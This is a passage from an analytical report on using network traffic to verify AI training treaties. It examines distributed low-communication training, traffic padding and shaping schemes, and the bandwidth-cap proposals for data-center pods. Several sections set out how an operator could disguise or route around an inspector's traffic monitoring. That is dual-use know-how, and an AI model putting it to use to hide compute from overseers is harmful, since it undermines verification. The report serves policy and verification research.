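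In the simulator, bandwidth affects hardware cost mainly when it is very low. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes $13 million of hardware at 1 Gb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s and $119 million at 30 Mb/s. At 10 Mb/s the cost jumps to $2.8 billion, because the cheapest arrangement then needs more than 3,000 sites.

Rahman nevertheless advises against limiting internet speeds. Authorities would have to slow household connections as well, and a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a better connection. Rahman also rates monitoring internet traffic as "very low" in effectiveness. The sites could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mb/s each, which is below the average speed of an American household connection, and could send the data through intermediaries in almost any irregular pattern.

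The study recommends these measures instead:

- **A chip registry with location checks.** Distributed training needs more chips than a single cluster would, so large purchases are harder to hide.
- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many installers and technicians, any of whom could report the project.
- **A limit on memory as well as computing power.** Fifty older A100s have about the computing power of 16 H100s but three times the memory. Requiring registration above 1,280 GB would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 to about 91 billion parameters, and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half.
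- **Inspections at short notice.** Finding one site could lead investigators to the others.

Rahman's conclusion about traffic monitoring applies to unknown sites hidden among millions of internet customers. Monitoring a declared data center is much easier because the inspector knows where the chips are and which cables are tapped. A bandwidth limit on those cables also would not slow home internet connections, and researchers have begun using a prototype to test such a limit against DiLoCo.

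### What the inspector could still see

Low-communication training removes the two most obvious signs of a conventional run, its very high average traffic volume and its burst of traffic after every step. LLMPrism could identify the parallelism of conventional jobs from one minute of flow records. If workers exchanged updates every 83 minutes, as in the 500-step example, most one-minute records would contain no exchange.

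Plain DiLoCo still produces recognizable bursts. In the trillion-parameter example, every worker would send 500 GB at about the same moment, more than 500 times in a month. An inspector would need hours or days of records to notice the pattern, but a large run lasts long enough for that.

Streaming can make even these bursts disappear. With 500 equal fragments, each worker would send 1 GB at every step. On a link with just enough capacity, this would look like a constant flow of 0.1 GB/s. On a faster link, the timing of the training steps would be visible again, but each transfer would be one two-thousandth the size of a conventional exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo weakens the pattern further because its workers no longer have to stay synchronized, so their transfers need not coincide.

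Douillard and colleagues evened out their traffic to save bandwidth, not to hide anything. Fragments made of whole layers had left some steps without any exchange, so they grouped smaller pieces of the model into fragments of nearly equal size. One fragment remained much larger than the others because it held the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. It would have produced a bigger transfer once every 24 steps. The team also tried splitting such tables, which worked about as well, but dropped the idea mainly because it complicated the software. An operator who wanted to remove this last irregularity therefore probably could.

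Traffic caused by breakdowns is harder to spread out over time. When a Decoupled DiLoCo worker has been offline for too long, it copies the weights and the optimizer's running averages from another worker, a total of three values per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is 6 TB, which takes nearly 17 hours to send over a 0.1 GB/s link.

Workers must exchange some information however the operator schedules it, because otherwise they would end up with separate models. A Covenant-72B contributor who participated in the first 110,000 steps would have uploaded about 7 TB, compared with 16,000 TB for uncompressed two-byte exchanges at every step. None of these experiments shows how much lower the total could go.

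## Which of the visible signals can an operator pad, reshape or falsify?

An operator can also change how its traffic looks without changing the workload. Network engineers developed the standard methods as privacy protections, and some are options in encryption schemes that an AI cluster may already use. Researchers have measured the overhead of these protections and how often better classifiers defeated them, mostly on Tor.

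### Padding and fixed-rate tunnels in IPsec

IPsec's ESP has a padding field of up to 255 bytes, mainly to fit the data to the cipher. Kent (2005), in *RFC 4303*, considers this field too short to hide a packet's true size and adds a separate one for longer padding. The receiver can remove the longer padding because the packet inside includes its own length. A sender can also transmit dummy packets, which the receiver discards. The code that marks a packet as a dummy is encrypted, so a dummy packet looks like any other packet on a tap.

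According to Kent, the most secure choice would be to send packets of one size at a constant rate and fill every gap with dummy packets. Anyone tapping the link would then see the same steady stream whether the link was busy or idle. Kent doubted that this would be practical in many settings, because every encrypted connection would need its own share of the bandwidth at all times.

Padding each packet separately also wastes bandwidth. In *RFC 9347*, Hopps describes a tunnel that packs small packets together and splits large ones. In one example, packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes enter the tunnel and leave in four outer packets with 1,400-byte payloads. The largest packet spans three of them, and the last 800 bytes are padding. A tap would record four evenly spaced packets of equal size.

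On a network whose packets can hold 1,500 bytes, padding a 40-byte packet to full size adds 3,515 percent overhead. Packing it with other data into a full-size outer packet adds only about 4 percent, provided there is enough data to fill the outer packet. With 9,000-byte packets, packing adds 0.65 percent. Packing at that size delays a small packet by about 7 microseconds on a 10 Gb/s link and about 0.09 microseconds on an 800 Gb/s link, because the receiver has to wait for the rest of the outer packet. The largest overhead comes from keeping up the sending rate when there is no data to send.

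Hopps permits a tunnel to send at a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path, because such a tunnel doesn't slow down when the network is congested. An AI operator's own cluster would qualify. Elsewhere, the tunnel slows down when the network loses packets, and an observer can see the change. Hopps considers this harmless unless the hidden traffic itself causes the congestion. strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)* documents the same design for an open-source IPsec program.

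### Padding on a single cable

IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023) adds a similar option, MAC Privacy protection, to MACsec. It puts one or more Ethernet frames and padding inside an encrypted frame, which hides the original frames' sizes and hardware addresses. A tap still shows the addresses of the two devices that wrap and unwrap the frames.

An operator can use MAC Privacy protection in two ways, through privacy frames or a privacy channel. Privacy frames hide addresses and can hide sizes, but they leave almost as soon as the original frames would have. A privacy channel sends frames of a fixed size at regular intervals. Fedyk (2022), in *MAC Privacy Protection Overview*, says the channel completely hides the traffic's outward appearance but adds some delay. Seaman (2020), in *MAC Privacy protection*, an early draft of the standard's text, warns that tuning the frame size or schedule to suit the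 traffic can reveal what kind of traffic it is.

*MACsec Privacy Frame Stats* (Fedyk, 2021) describes a case where a device received 250 frames of 1,572 bytes each, or 393,000 bytes in total. Only 170,516 bytes were user data, and 107 of the frames held only padding. Someone tapping the cable would have counted 393,000 bytes whether the frames were full or empty. The receiving device counts user data and padding separately, but that device belongs to the operator.

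### How padding held up on Tor

Constant-rate padding has resisted classifiers much better than lighter padding. BuFLO and Tamaraw both use it to defend against website fingerprinting. Tamaraw sends packets at a fixed rate in each direction and pads each page's packet count up to the next multiple of a set number, so many pages produce identical traces.

The table gives overheads and attack accuracies that Sirinam and Juarez measured in 2018. Each accuracy is for the most accurate of six attacks. The last column comes from Khajavi and Wang (2025). *Lightening the Load* lists the strongest published attack on each defense.

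| Defense | Extra data | Extra time | Best attack, 2018 | Best attack, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD (adaptive padding) | 64% | 0% | 90.7% | 96.6% |
| Walkie-Talkie (makes pages look alike) | 31% | 34% | 49.7% | 93.9% |
| BuFLO (constant rate) | 246% | 137% | 13.5% | Not listed |
| Tamaraw (constant rate) | 328% | 242% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

The 93.9 percent figure for Walkie-Talkie probably refers to a weaker version of the defense. Sirinam and Juarez tested a version that matches pages in pairs, which limits an attacker to about 50 percent. Their attack scored 87.2 percent when each user instead picked a decoy page at random.

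WTF-PAD's dummy packets disturb some patterns at random and leave others intact. A neural network can find the surviving patterns anywhere in a trace. The attack that scored 96.6 percent first counts the packets in each direction in each 44-millisecond interval, which smooths out small changes in timing.

Other low-overhead defenses also became less effective against newer attacks. *RegulaTor* (2020) reported that the lighter version of its defense limited the Tik-Tok attack to 34.8 percent, but by 2025 the best attack on RegulaTor scored 67.4 percent. *WFDefProxy* (2021) measured 68 percent extra data and almost no delay for FRONT, which adds random padding mainly near the start of a page. Deep-learning attacks scored above 59 percent against FRONT in those tests, and a later attack reached 95.9 percent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025)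 still says this kind of padding substantially weakens deep-learning attacks, which is hard to accept for WTF-PAD and FRONT given the later results.

Tamaraw's padding mathematically limits how often any attacker can identify the page. If ten padded traces are identical and the most common page produced four of them, an attacker can do no better than guess that page and be right 40 percent of the time. Khajavi and Wang average this limit over all traces. They also built a version that switches to lighter padding once it has narrowed down the kind of page. In its high-privacy mode, the limit stayed below 30 percent. At a more efficient setting, it cut the average extra data from 258 to 223 percent and the extra time from 199 to 135 percent.

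These overheads vary widely with the settings and the network. *WFDefProxy*, which ran Tamaraw on the real Tor network, measured 142 percent extra data and only 30 percent extra time.

The attackers in these tests trained on padded traffic, which they could record by running the defense themselves. An inspector may have no recordings of an operator's private padding scheme, so even a low-overhead scheme could work better against an inspector than it did in these tests. But Tamaraw still reveals a page's total size, rounded up, which sets an upper limit on the data it contained.

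### What padding would cost on a GPU network

A constant rate is a poor fit for gradient traffic because gradients come in short bursts. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each GPU sends about 6.3 GB in every 6.2-second step. A 400 Gb/s link could carry that in 0.13 seconds and would be idle for the other 98 percent of the step. The table compares three ways of using such a link, assuming the GPUs stop computing during the exchange and send nothing else.

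| Sending pattern | Exchange | Whole step | Data sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts without padding | 0.13 s | 6.2 s | 6.3 GB |
| Constant 50 GB/s | 0.13 s | 6.2 s | 310 GB |
| Constant 5 GB/s | 1.3 s | 7.3 s | 37 GB |

The operator sends 49 times as much data at the full rate and about six times as much at a tenth of that rate. The lower rate slows training by 18 percent, although training software could hide some of the delay by computing during the exchange.

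The effect of padding on a network depends on how far the extra data travels. On a MACsec cable, the device at the far end removes the padding, so the padding uses only capacity that was idle anyway. On a fast cable, data would also wait well under a microsecond for the next fixed-size frame. Padding each cable could therefore be practical if the network equipment supported it at full speed.

Dummy packets in an IPsec tunnel between two servers cross every switch on the path. Using a separate constant-rate tunnel for each partner also divides the link's bandwidth, which was Kent's objection. In Liu and colleagues' 512-GPU job, a GPU had up to nine partners on the network. With nine, each tunnel would get about 44 Gb/s of a 400 Gb/s link. Hiding which GPUs were partners would require tunnels from each GPU to all 511 others, with less than 0.8 Gb/s per tunnel.

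Dummy packets in the switches can also delay real ones. A collective operation finishes only when its slowest flow does, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that queues at switch ports add about 20 microseconds to the slowest messages, enough to hurt performance significantly. *MonkeyTree* reports that congestion is worst when gradient exchanges from different jobs collide. With constant-rate tunnels, flows that now collide only intermittently would compete all the time.

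Tests of ordinary congestion suggest how much this might slow training. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a stress test with three jobs of thousands of GPUs each, all exchanging data constantly. The worst-affected job lost only 5 percent of its bandwidth. By contrast, *TRANSIT* (2026) cites research on production clusters in which congestion slowed training by more than 30 percent in some settings.

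The layout of the network probably explains part of this range. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) found that jobs mostly slowed by 15 percent or less when all their GPUs shared one switch, because their traffic avoided the core of the network. The core had too little capacity for every link to run at full speed, so constant full-rate tunnels across such a core would be impossible.

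Delaying every message would also slow training much more than delaying a few. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) modeled a run on 4,096 GPUs in which some messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5. When one message in a thousand was late, training slowed by 0.1 percent. The model interpolates linearly with the share of late messages, so delaying every message would make each step take very roughly twice as long.

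All of these results concern congestion and delay in general, so the overhead of padding a GPU cluster's traffic is still a guess. It would certainly be lower for low-communication training. The trillion-parameter example with an exchange every 500 steps averages 0.1 GB/s per worker, and a constant stream large enough to hide that traffic would use little of a modern link's bandwidth.

### Ranking the signals

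*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) classifies defenses by whether they change the size, direction or timing of packets. A defense that changes only one of these leaves the others for an observer to use. A data center's operator can change all three and also writes the packet headers. The table ranks the signals from least to most trustworthy, according to who produces them and what prevents a false value.

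| Signal | Who produces it | What limits falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Software counters, logs and switch records | The operator's equipment | Only disagreement with other evidence |
| Job numbers, key indexes and port numbers | The operator's software | The receiving machine has to understand them, but the operator controls that machine too |
| Network addresses | The operator's software | The packet still has to reach the right machine |
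| Sizes of individual packets | The sender | The sender can split, combine or pad packets, but all of them add to the total |
| Timing, by the inspector's clock | The sender chooses when to send | The sender can't transmit a result before computing it, and delay slows the work |
| Total bytes, by the inspector's meter | The inspector's device | Padding can only raise the total |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. For example, an operator might find it easier to delay its packets than to reroute them under false addresses. The top and bottom rows are much clearer, because the operator can write any number in a log, but every gigabyte it moves across a metered cable adds a gigabyte to the count.

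According to this ranking, the most informative methods rely on signals the operator can influence. LLMPrism, for example, depends on addresses, flow sizes and timing. A byte count reveals far less about the work, but the operator has much less control over it.

### What a low byte count proves

A byte count sets an upper limit on how much information crossed a link, however the operator encrypted, labeled or scheduled the traffic. If the inspector's meter counts B bytes in an hour, those bytes can hold at most 8B bits of information. Headers, repeated packets and padding use up part of the count, so the amount of useful data can only be smaller.

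A high byte count proves very little about what a link carried. 810 GB of traffic could be one full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B, the KV caches for about 1.6 million prompt tokens, or nothing but dummy data. An operator trying to demonstrate compliance has good reason to avoid padding, because it makes a lightly used link look heavily used. An operator that pads for privacy can't show a low count, so negotiators might consider banning padding on monitored links.

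A bandwidth limit works only if the meter covers every path. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, calculates that moving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kb/s would take more than three years. A very slow leak may therefore be tolerable. Over an unmonitored 1 Gb/s cable, the transfer would take about nine minutes. Inspectors would have to trace the cables physically, because they can't rely on the operator's network diagram.

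The meter also has to count continuously. Checking one fiber out of 256 at random, as nacicankaya proposes for capturing content, gives an estimate of the total but no firm upper limit. On a fiber with optical-layer encryption, a meter can establish only the link's capacity.

The operator and the inspector both have to trust the meter. nacicankaya recommends making taps simple enough to inspect and letting the operator attach its own optical splitter to each tap's output. The operator could then check, but not alter, every report sent to the inspector. A device that only counts bytes could be simpler than these taps.

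Packet timing and spare header fields can also carry information, and nacicankaya describes proposed devices, called active wardens, that normalize both.

Finally, the inspector has to allow for compression. One gigabyte holds 500 million gradient values at two bytes each. At Covenant-72B's compression of about 0.22 bits per parameter, the same gigabyte holds an update for a model with roughly 37 billion parameters. The inspector therefore has to compare the count with the smallest amount of data the forbidden training could use, and researchers keep reducing that amount.

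## Are byte counts enough to rule out large-scale training?

A low byte count is evidence against training only if the training would have needed more bytes than the meter recorded. An agreement could try to guarantee this by capping bandwidth. The operator would divide its data center into pods, with fast links inside each pod and links between pods that are too slow for them to train a model together. The inspector would then need only one number per link. Published suggestions for the cap range from 1 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s, and the lowest and highest rest on different assumptions.

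### From Fixed Set to existing data centers

Kulp and colleagues proposed such pods in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the design as one in which each chip could connect at high speed only to a pre-approved group of chips. A tamper-resistant component would check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and the chips would stop working if it found any. Chips fail often in large clusters, so the pod would also need a secure way to accept replacements.

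The same work describes a looser version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips it may talk to. If chips encrypted everything they sent, the regulator could enforce this limit by controlling which chips received the keys, so encryption would help the inspector rather than hinder them. An operator that managed to tamper with only a few devices could still get around the limits by using those devices as a bridge to carry averaged gradients between pods.

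Fixed Set requires security features in the chips. Scher and Thiergart's version uses network equipment instead, so it would work with chips already in use, as long as inspectors could enter the building. A switch at the edge of each pod would have two speed settings, such as 400 Gb/s and 1 Mb/s, and inspectors and cameras would monitor which one was on. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a limit is easy to lift, which is convenient if the rules change but also a danger, because a government could decide to break them.

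### How Scher and Thiergart arrived at 1 Mb/s

They started from the gap between 131 GB/s of gradients and 85 KB/s of text for a pod of 128 GPUs. They expected an operator to use low-communication training, which they assumed could send 100 times less data in each exchange and exchange 100 times less often. This would reduce the gradient traffic to 13.1 MB/s. They wanted the cap to slow even this training about 100-fold, so they arrived at 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction.

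The 10,000-fold reduction that they allowed for in 2024 is still larger than the 2,200-fold reduction achieved by Covenant-72B, though the margin is shrinking.

An operator could also avoid exchanging gradients by using pipeline parallelism between pods. Scher and Thiergart work through a case with 128 pods, in which each token crosses a pod boundary as 5,000 two-byte numbers. The cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Even with 100-fold compression, the run would process 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

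The cap leaves a lawful service very little room, since the 85 KB/s of text already takes up two thirds of it. Scher and Thiergart's figures for writing answers imply about 8,000 tokens a second per pod. At nacicankaya's 250 bytes per token, that would need 2 MB/s, 16 times the cap. To stay under the cap, the operator would have to send bare tokens out of the pod and add the chatbot's packaging elsewhere.

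### The estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, repeat the comparison for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Scher supervised their project, so it is not an independent check of his proposal. They assume that a group of accelerators sends and receives one full set of gradients, at two bytes per value, in every ten-second step:

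(2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes) / 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

For inference, they take a node of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

They round these to 10¹¹ for training and 10⁶ for inference, a 100,000-fold gap. The unrounded gap is about 186,000-fold, an eighth of the one Scher and Thiergart found. Most of the difference comes from faster inference, since Scher and Thiergart assumed only about 300 tokens a second per GPU.

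A cap therefore has to rise as hardware improves. The 1.4 MB/s for this node is more than 11 times the 1 Mb/s cap suggested in 2024. It also slightly exceeds the 1 to 10 Mb/s default that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, although they treat 10,000 tokens a second as the high end and would let an operator negotiate a higher limit.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tested the idea on real hardware. They ran three kinds of work on two rented servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, and alerting software compared them with a limit.

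For the forbidden training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on web text for 400 steps across both servers, and then a small mixture-of-experts model. For the permitted inference, they used separate models to generate text, images and five-second videos. Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, as an operator might to stay below the limit.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
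| Conventional training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |
| DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | Nothing between exchanges, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

(One chart puts training at about 1 GB/s instead.) DiLoCo cut the total data sent from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged it because the spikes were far above both alert thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB in an hour.

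The gap between training and inference traffic is so wide that measurement errors hardly matter, but the setup favored a wide gap. The training software split the model's weights among all four GPUs, which had to collect them from one another during every step, so the link carried weights as well as gradients. Ordinary data parallelism would have sent less data. The text model ran inside a single server and answered about one question every two seconds, a tiny load compared with that of a commercial service.

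Image generation ran at the same rate, so peaks of 700 KB/s imply very roughly 1.4 MB per image. At that size, one image per second would exceed a 1 MB/s limit, and a rack of 72 GPUs could produce many more. Scher and Thiergart had worried about images and video for this reason and suggested limiting most pods to text. The prototype's results ease that worry only for lightly used image services.

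The DiLoCo test is easy to overrate because Sarbakysh and Moskvin used the plain method, without compressing the updates or spreading them over time. An update for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB at two bytes per value. Compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's updates, it would be about 220 MB, and an operator could send nine an hour and stay under 2 GB. If the operator also sent them at a steady rate, neither alert would go off. Nobody has run that test. An 8-billion-parameter model would also be small to be a concern under a treaty. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be 27 GB and take nearly 14 hours to send at 2 GB an hour.

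Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge their prototype's limits. They tested it on four GPUs connected without NVLink or InfiniBand, so the results show little about how it would perform on a production cluster. The tests also left out common techniques such as KV caching. Because the program sampled traffic every 15 seconds, an operator could send bursts between readings, although these would eventually show up in the hourly total. The program monitored only the main network card and the PCIe links, so it would have missed traffic on a management network.

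Most importantly, the counts came from a monitoring program running on machines that the operator controlled, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the program "trivially spoofable." The prototype is therefore evidence that the signal is informative, but not that an inspector could trust it. An inspector's own meter on the cable would fix most of this. Enforcing a hard cap would also make the sampling interval irrelevant. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a developer called Amodo has separately built such a limiter into programmable network cards.

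### Lucid Computing's design

In August 2026, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposed a cap of 1 Gb/s per pod, a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's. The design is untested. Lucid Computing is developing a version for trials, so it has an interest in the idea. The company used Anthropic's Claude to generate the estimates.

The design allows so much more traffic because it also restricts memory. Each pod is just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 GPUs serving a model with 6 trillion parameters, which Lucid guesses is the size of a current frontier model. The rack has 13.5 TB of GPU memory, or 30.5 TB including CPU memory. Serving the model takes about 6 TB. Training a model ten times larger would take at least 480 TB, so a single copy would have to span at least 16 pods. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the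 traffic within a copy.

Lucid also puts a router in front of the pods to assign each request to a random pod. Users would barely notice, but a training pipeline spread over 16 pods has to send each token's activations to the pod with the next layers. With random routing, only one message in 16 reaches the right pod.

Lucid's formula for the slowdown is

τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β).

Here τ is the number of tokens per second that each pod could contribute to training without restrictions, which Lucid puts at 12,000. S is the number of pods that share a copy, 16. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between these pods twice, once forwards and once backwards, and each crossing transfers b, about 8 KB after fourfold compression. The chance of reaching a useful pod, f, is 1/16, and the cap, β, is 125 MB/s. The result is about 370, which Lucid rounds down to "at least 350."

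At least one of these inputs looks wrong. Rahman lists the same rack at 162 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations a second) for 16-bit numbers, which suggests about 324 for 8-bit numbers. Lucid's figures imply 720, probably because NVIDIA also quotes a higher speed for sparse arithmetic, which ordinary training doesn't use. With the lower speed, the slowdown relative to unrestricted training falls to a factor of about 170. The forbidden run would still take just as long, because bandwidth limits its speed.

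The random router matters more. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind each router, it could fill one router's group with pods that all hold the same layers, so that every message would reach a pod that can use it. Lucid estimates that the slowdown would then fall to about 25. It recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, moving a pod's share of the model through the capped link would take 30 to 70 hours.

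The restrictions would also burden honest operators. Each pod could only answer requests, so web searches and other tools would have to run outside it. Random routing would prevent a conversation from returning to the pod that had cached it, so the new pod would have to process the whole conversation again.

### Bandwidth or memory?

The trillion-parameter example of low-communication training averaged 0.1 GB/s per worker, with a 500 GB update every 500 steps (83 minutes). At Covenant-72B's settings, the same model would need a 27 GB update every 30 steps (five minutes). The table shows how long each update would take to leave a pod under the different caps, for comparison with these intervals.

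| Cap | 500 GB update | 27 GB update | What the argument depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 1 Mb/s | 46 days | 2.5 days | Bandwidth |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s | 5.8 days | 7.6 hours | Bandwidth |
| Lucid Computing, 1 Gb/s | 67 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Pod memory |

Lucid's cap would leave enough time to send both updates before the next one was due. So it would do almost nothing to stop several pods from training this model together, as long as each pod could hold a full copy. At Lucid's count of 8 bytes per parameter, training a trillion parameters takes 8 TB, which fits in the rack's GPU memory. At Wojdyla's count of 16 bytes, the operator would also have to use some CPU memory.

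Random routing wouldn't help much either, because every pod needs the same averaged update and can use any piece of it. A hundred of these racks could reach Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about two months, if each ran at 40 percent of the speed that Rahman's figures imply. This estimate ignores the efficiency lost through infrequent exchanges. Lucid claims only to deter training of models larger than those the pods are built to serve, and its argument is reasonable within that limit. But a treaty that relied on it would have to accept joint training of any model that fits in a pod.

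Scher and Thiergart's cap doesn't depend on memory in this way. Their pods of 128 H100s have about 10 TB of memory, enough for a trillion parameters by the 8-byte count, but 1 Mb/s would allow only twelve 27 GB updates a month. Each pod would take about 22,000 steps between exchanges. In the *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tests, small models lost quality at gaps of 1,000 steps, so training with 22,000-step gaps would probably work badly, though nobody has published a test of gaps that long.

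A bandwidth cap protects much less against the training of small models. Covenant-72B's updates were about 2 GB, so a 1 Mb/s cap would allow one to be sent every four and a half hours. A cap therefore works well for an agreement about frontier models but poorly for one that also covers models of this size.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable", because improvements in distributed training mean that large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the warning. A hundredfold reduction is a serious objection to a cap of 1 Gb/s. Scher and Thiergart's calculation already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, so defeating their cap would take considerably more progress, but the cap also risks disrupting lawful services.

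A cap on each pod also limits a run that an operator divides among several companies' data centers, and nobody needs to know where the other pods are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that data volumes and addresses might expose such a run, but only if the cloud companies shared their records. The cap has no effect on the small unregistered sites in Rahman's study.

### Loading a model

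Even a lawful service has to load its model, and the weights are far larger than the text. Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator turn on the fast setting occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours.

That opening could also carry training updates. At 400 Gb/s, all the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, can be sent in 40 seconds. Using the opening for one exchange every 48 hours would roughly double the number of exchanges, since the cap already allows about that many with heavy compression. An operator that could open the link at any time would gain far more.

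Loading weights needs traffic in only one direction, so the inspector could limit the fast setting to data entering the pod. The pods would still have to send their updates over the slow link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest going further and passing the weights through a server that the inspector trusts, which would check that they belonged to an approved model. The operator would then have to expose its weights to that server, which a byte count was supposed to avoid.

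At Lucid's cap, loading the 6 trillion parameters in its example would take about 13 hours at one byte per parameter. That delay is tolerable for a model that stays in place for weeks, so no exception is needed.

Caps would also rule out some legitimate ways of running a service. Llama 3.1 405B's KV cache for a 100,000-token prompt is about 52 GB. Sending it to another pod would take seven minutes at 1 Gb/s and nearly five days at 1 Mb/s, so the machines that process prompts and those that generate answers would have to share a pod.

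### Reinforcement learning and small fine-tuning

The gap between training and inference is widest in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text and every weight changes at each step. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time on inference, as the model generates many answers for software to score. Training then adjusts the weights to favor the better ones.

An operator could use one pod to adjust the weights and 99 pods to generate answers. The 99 pods would send out text, which every cap is designed to permit. They would also occasionally need fresh weights, which would look like loading a new model. Refreshing Llama 3.1 405B would take under two hours at Lucid's cap and 75 days at 1 Mb/s, so a tight cap would at least stop the operator from refreshing all the weights often.

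The operator could get around this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the additional set had a billion weights, a refresh would be 2 GB, which would take 16 seconds to send at Lucid's cap, 33 minutes at 1 MB/s and four and a half hours at 1 Mb/s. LoRA therefore reduces the gap between training and inference under all three caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both LoRA and reinforcement learning as cases they did not analyze.

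Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a cap on gradients would restrict only a small part of the work if developers came to use most of their computation to generate training data. They thought the limits would have to change as training methods changed, or might stop working altogether.

### Training inside one pod

A cap on outside links, however tight, cannot stop a pod from training by itself. With a tight enough cap, the largest run an operator can carry out is roughly what one pod can do alone, so what the agreement prevents depends on the size of the pod.

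The table uses Rahman's figures for several kinds of pod. The largest model is the one whose weights and other training state fill the pod's memory at 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations. The training time is for 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in the 2025 treaty proposal that Rahman discusses, with the chips running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed.

| Pod | Chips | Memory | Largest model | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
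|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's example, H100 | 128 | 10 TB | 0.6 trillion parameters | 7.5 months |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 14 TB | 0.9 trillion | 6 months |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 3 trillion | 4 months |
| Google TPU v5p | 8,960 | 851 TB | 53 trillion | 1 week |

Every pod in the table could exceed the threshold within a year without sending any gradients across its boundary. The same proposal would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, which the NVIDIA rack could reach in 18 days.

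Google's pod, by contrast, could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks. At the 8 bytes per parameter that Lucid assumes, it could also hold the 60-trillion-parameter model that Lucid's design is meant to prevent. Neither bandwidth nor memory would restrict it. The pod's TPU v5p is an older chip, and Google's newer superpods are larger.

Chip makers are building larger pods because larger pods make training and inference more efficient. An agreement that relied on caps would have to counter this trend by limiting the number of chips in a pod or by making operators divide large pods and leave some of their fast links unused. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 GPUs partly because inference gains a good deal from pods of about that size. A stricter limit would make lawful services more expensive, while a looser one would allow more undetected training.

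A hidden radio transmitter could also bypass the cap. At the speed of a 5G phone, it could carry about 500 Mb/s, 500 times Scher and Thiergart's cap, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

### Which treaty questions a byte count can answer

A byte count is most useful for working out what pods did together, and gives very little information about what happened inside any one of them.

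| Question | Can a byte count answer it? | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did several pods train a model too large for any one of them? | Yes, by calculation, under all three caps | Control of every path out of the pods; for Lucid's cap, random routing that the operator can't influence |
| Did several pods train a large model that fits in one pod? | Only if the cap is far below 1 Gb/s | Regular reviews of how far developers can compress updates |
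| Did one pod train a model alone? | No | A limit on pod size, or measurements from inside the pod, such as power draw |
| Was a pod doing reinforcement learning or fine-tuning instead of serving users? | Usually not | Evidence about where its answers went and whether its weights changed |
| Did a pod serve only approved models? | No | A check on the weights or on samples of the answers |
| Did a complete set of weights leave the pod? | Yes, if the outgoing total was too small to hold it | An estimate of how far the weights can be compressed |

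The last use has a precedent outside treaties. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to make stealing a model's weights impractically slow.

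## How can encrypted traffic be checked against what the operator declares?

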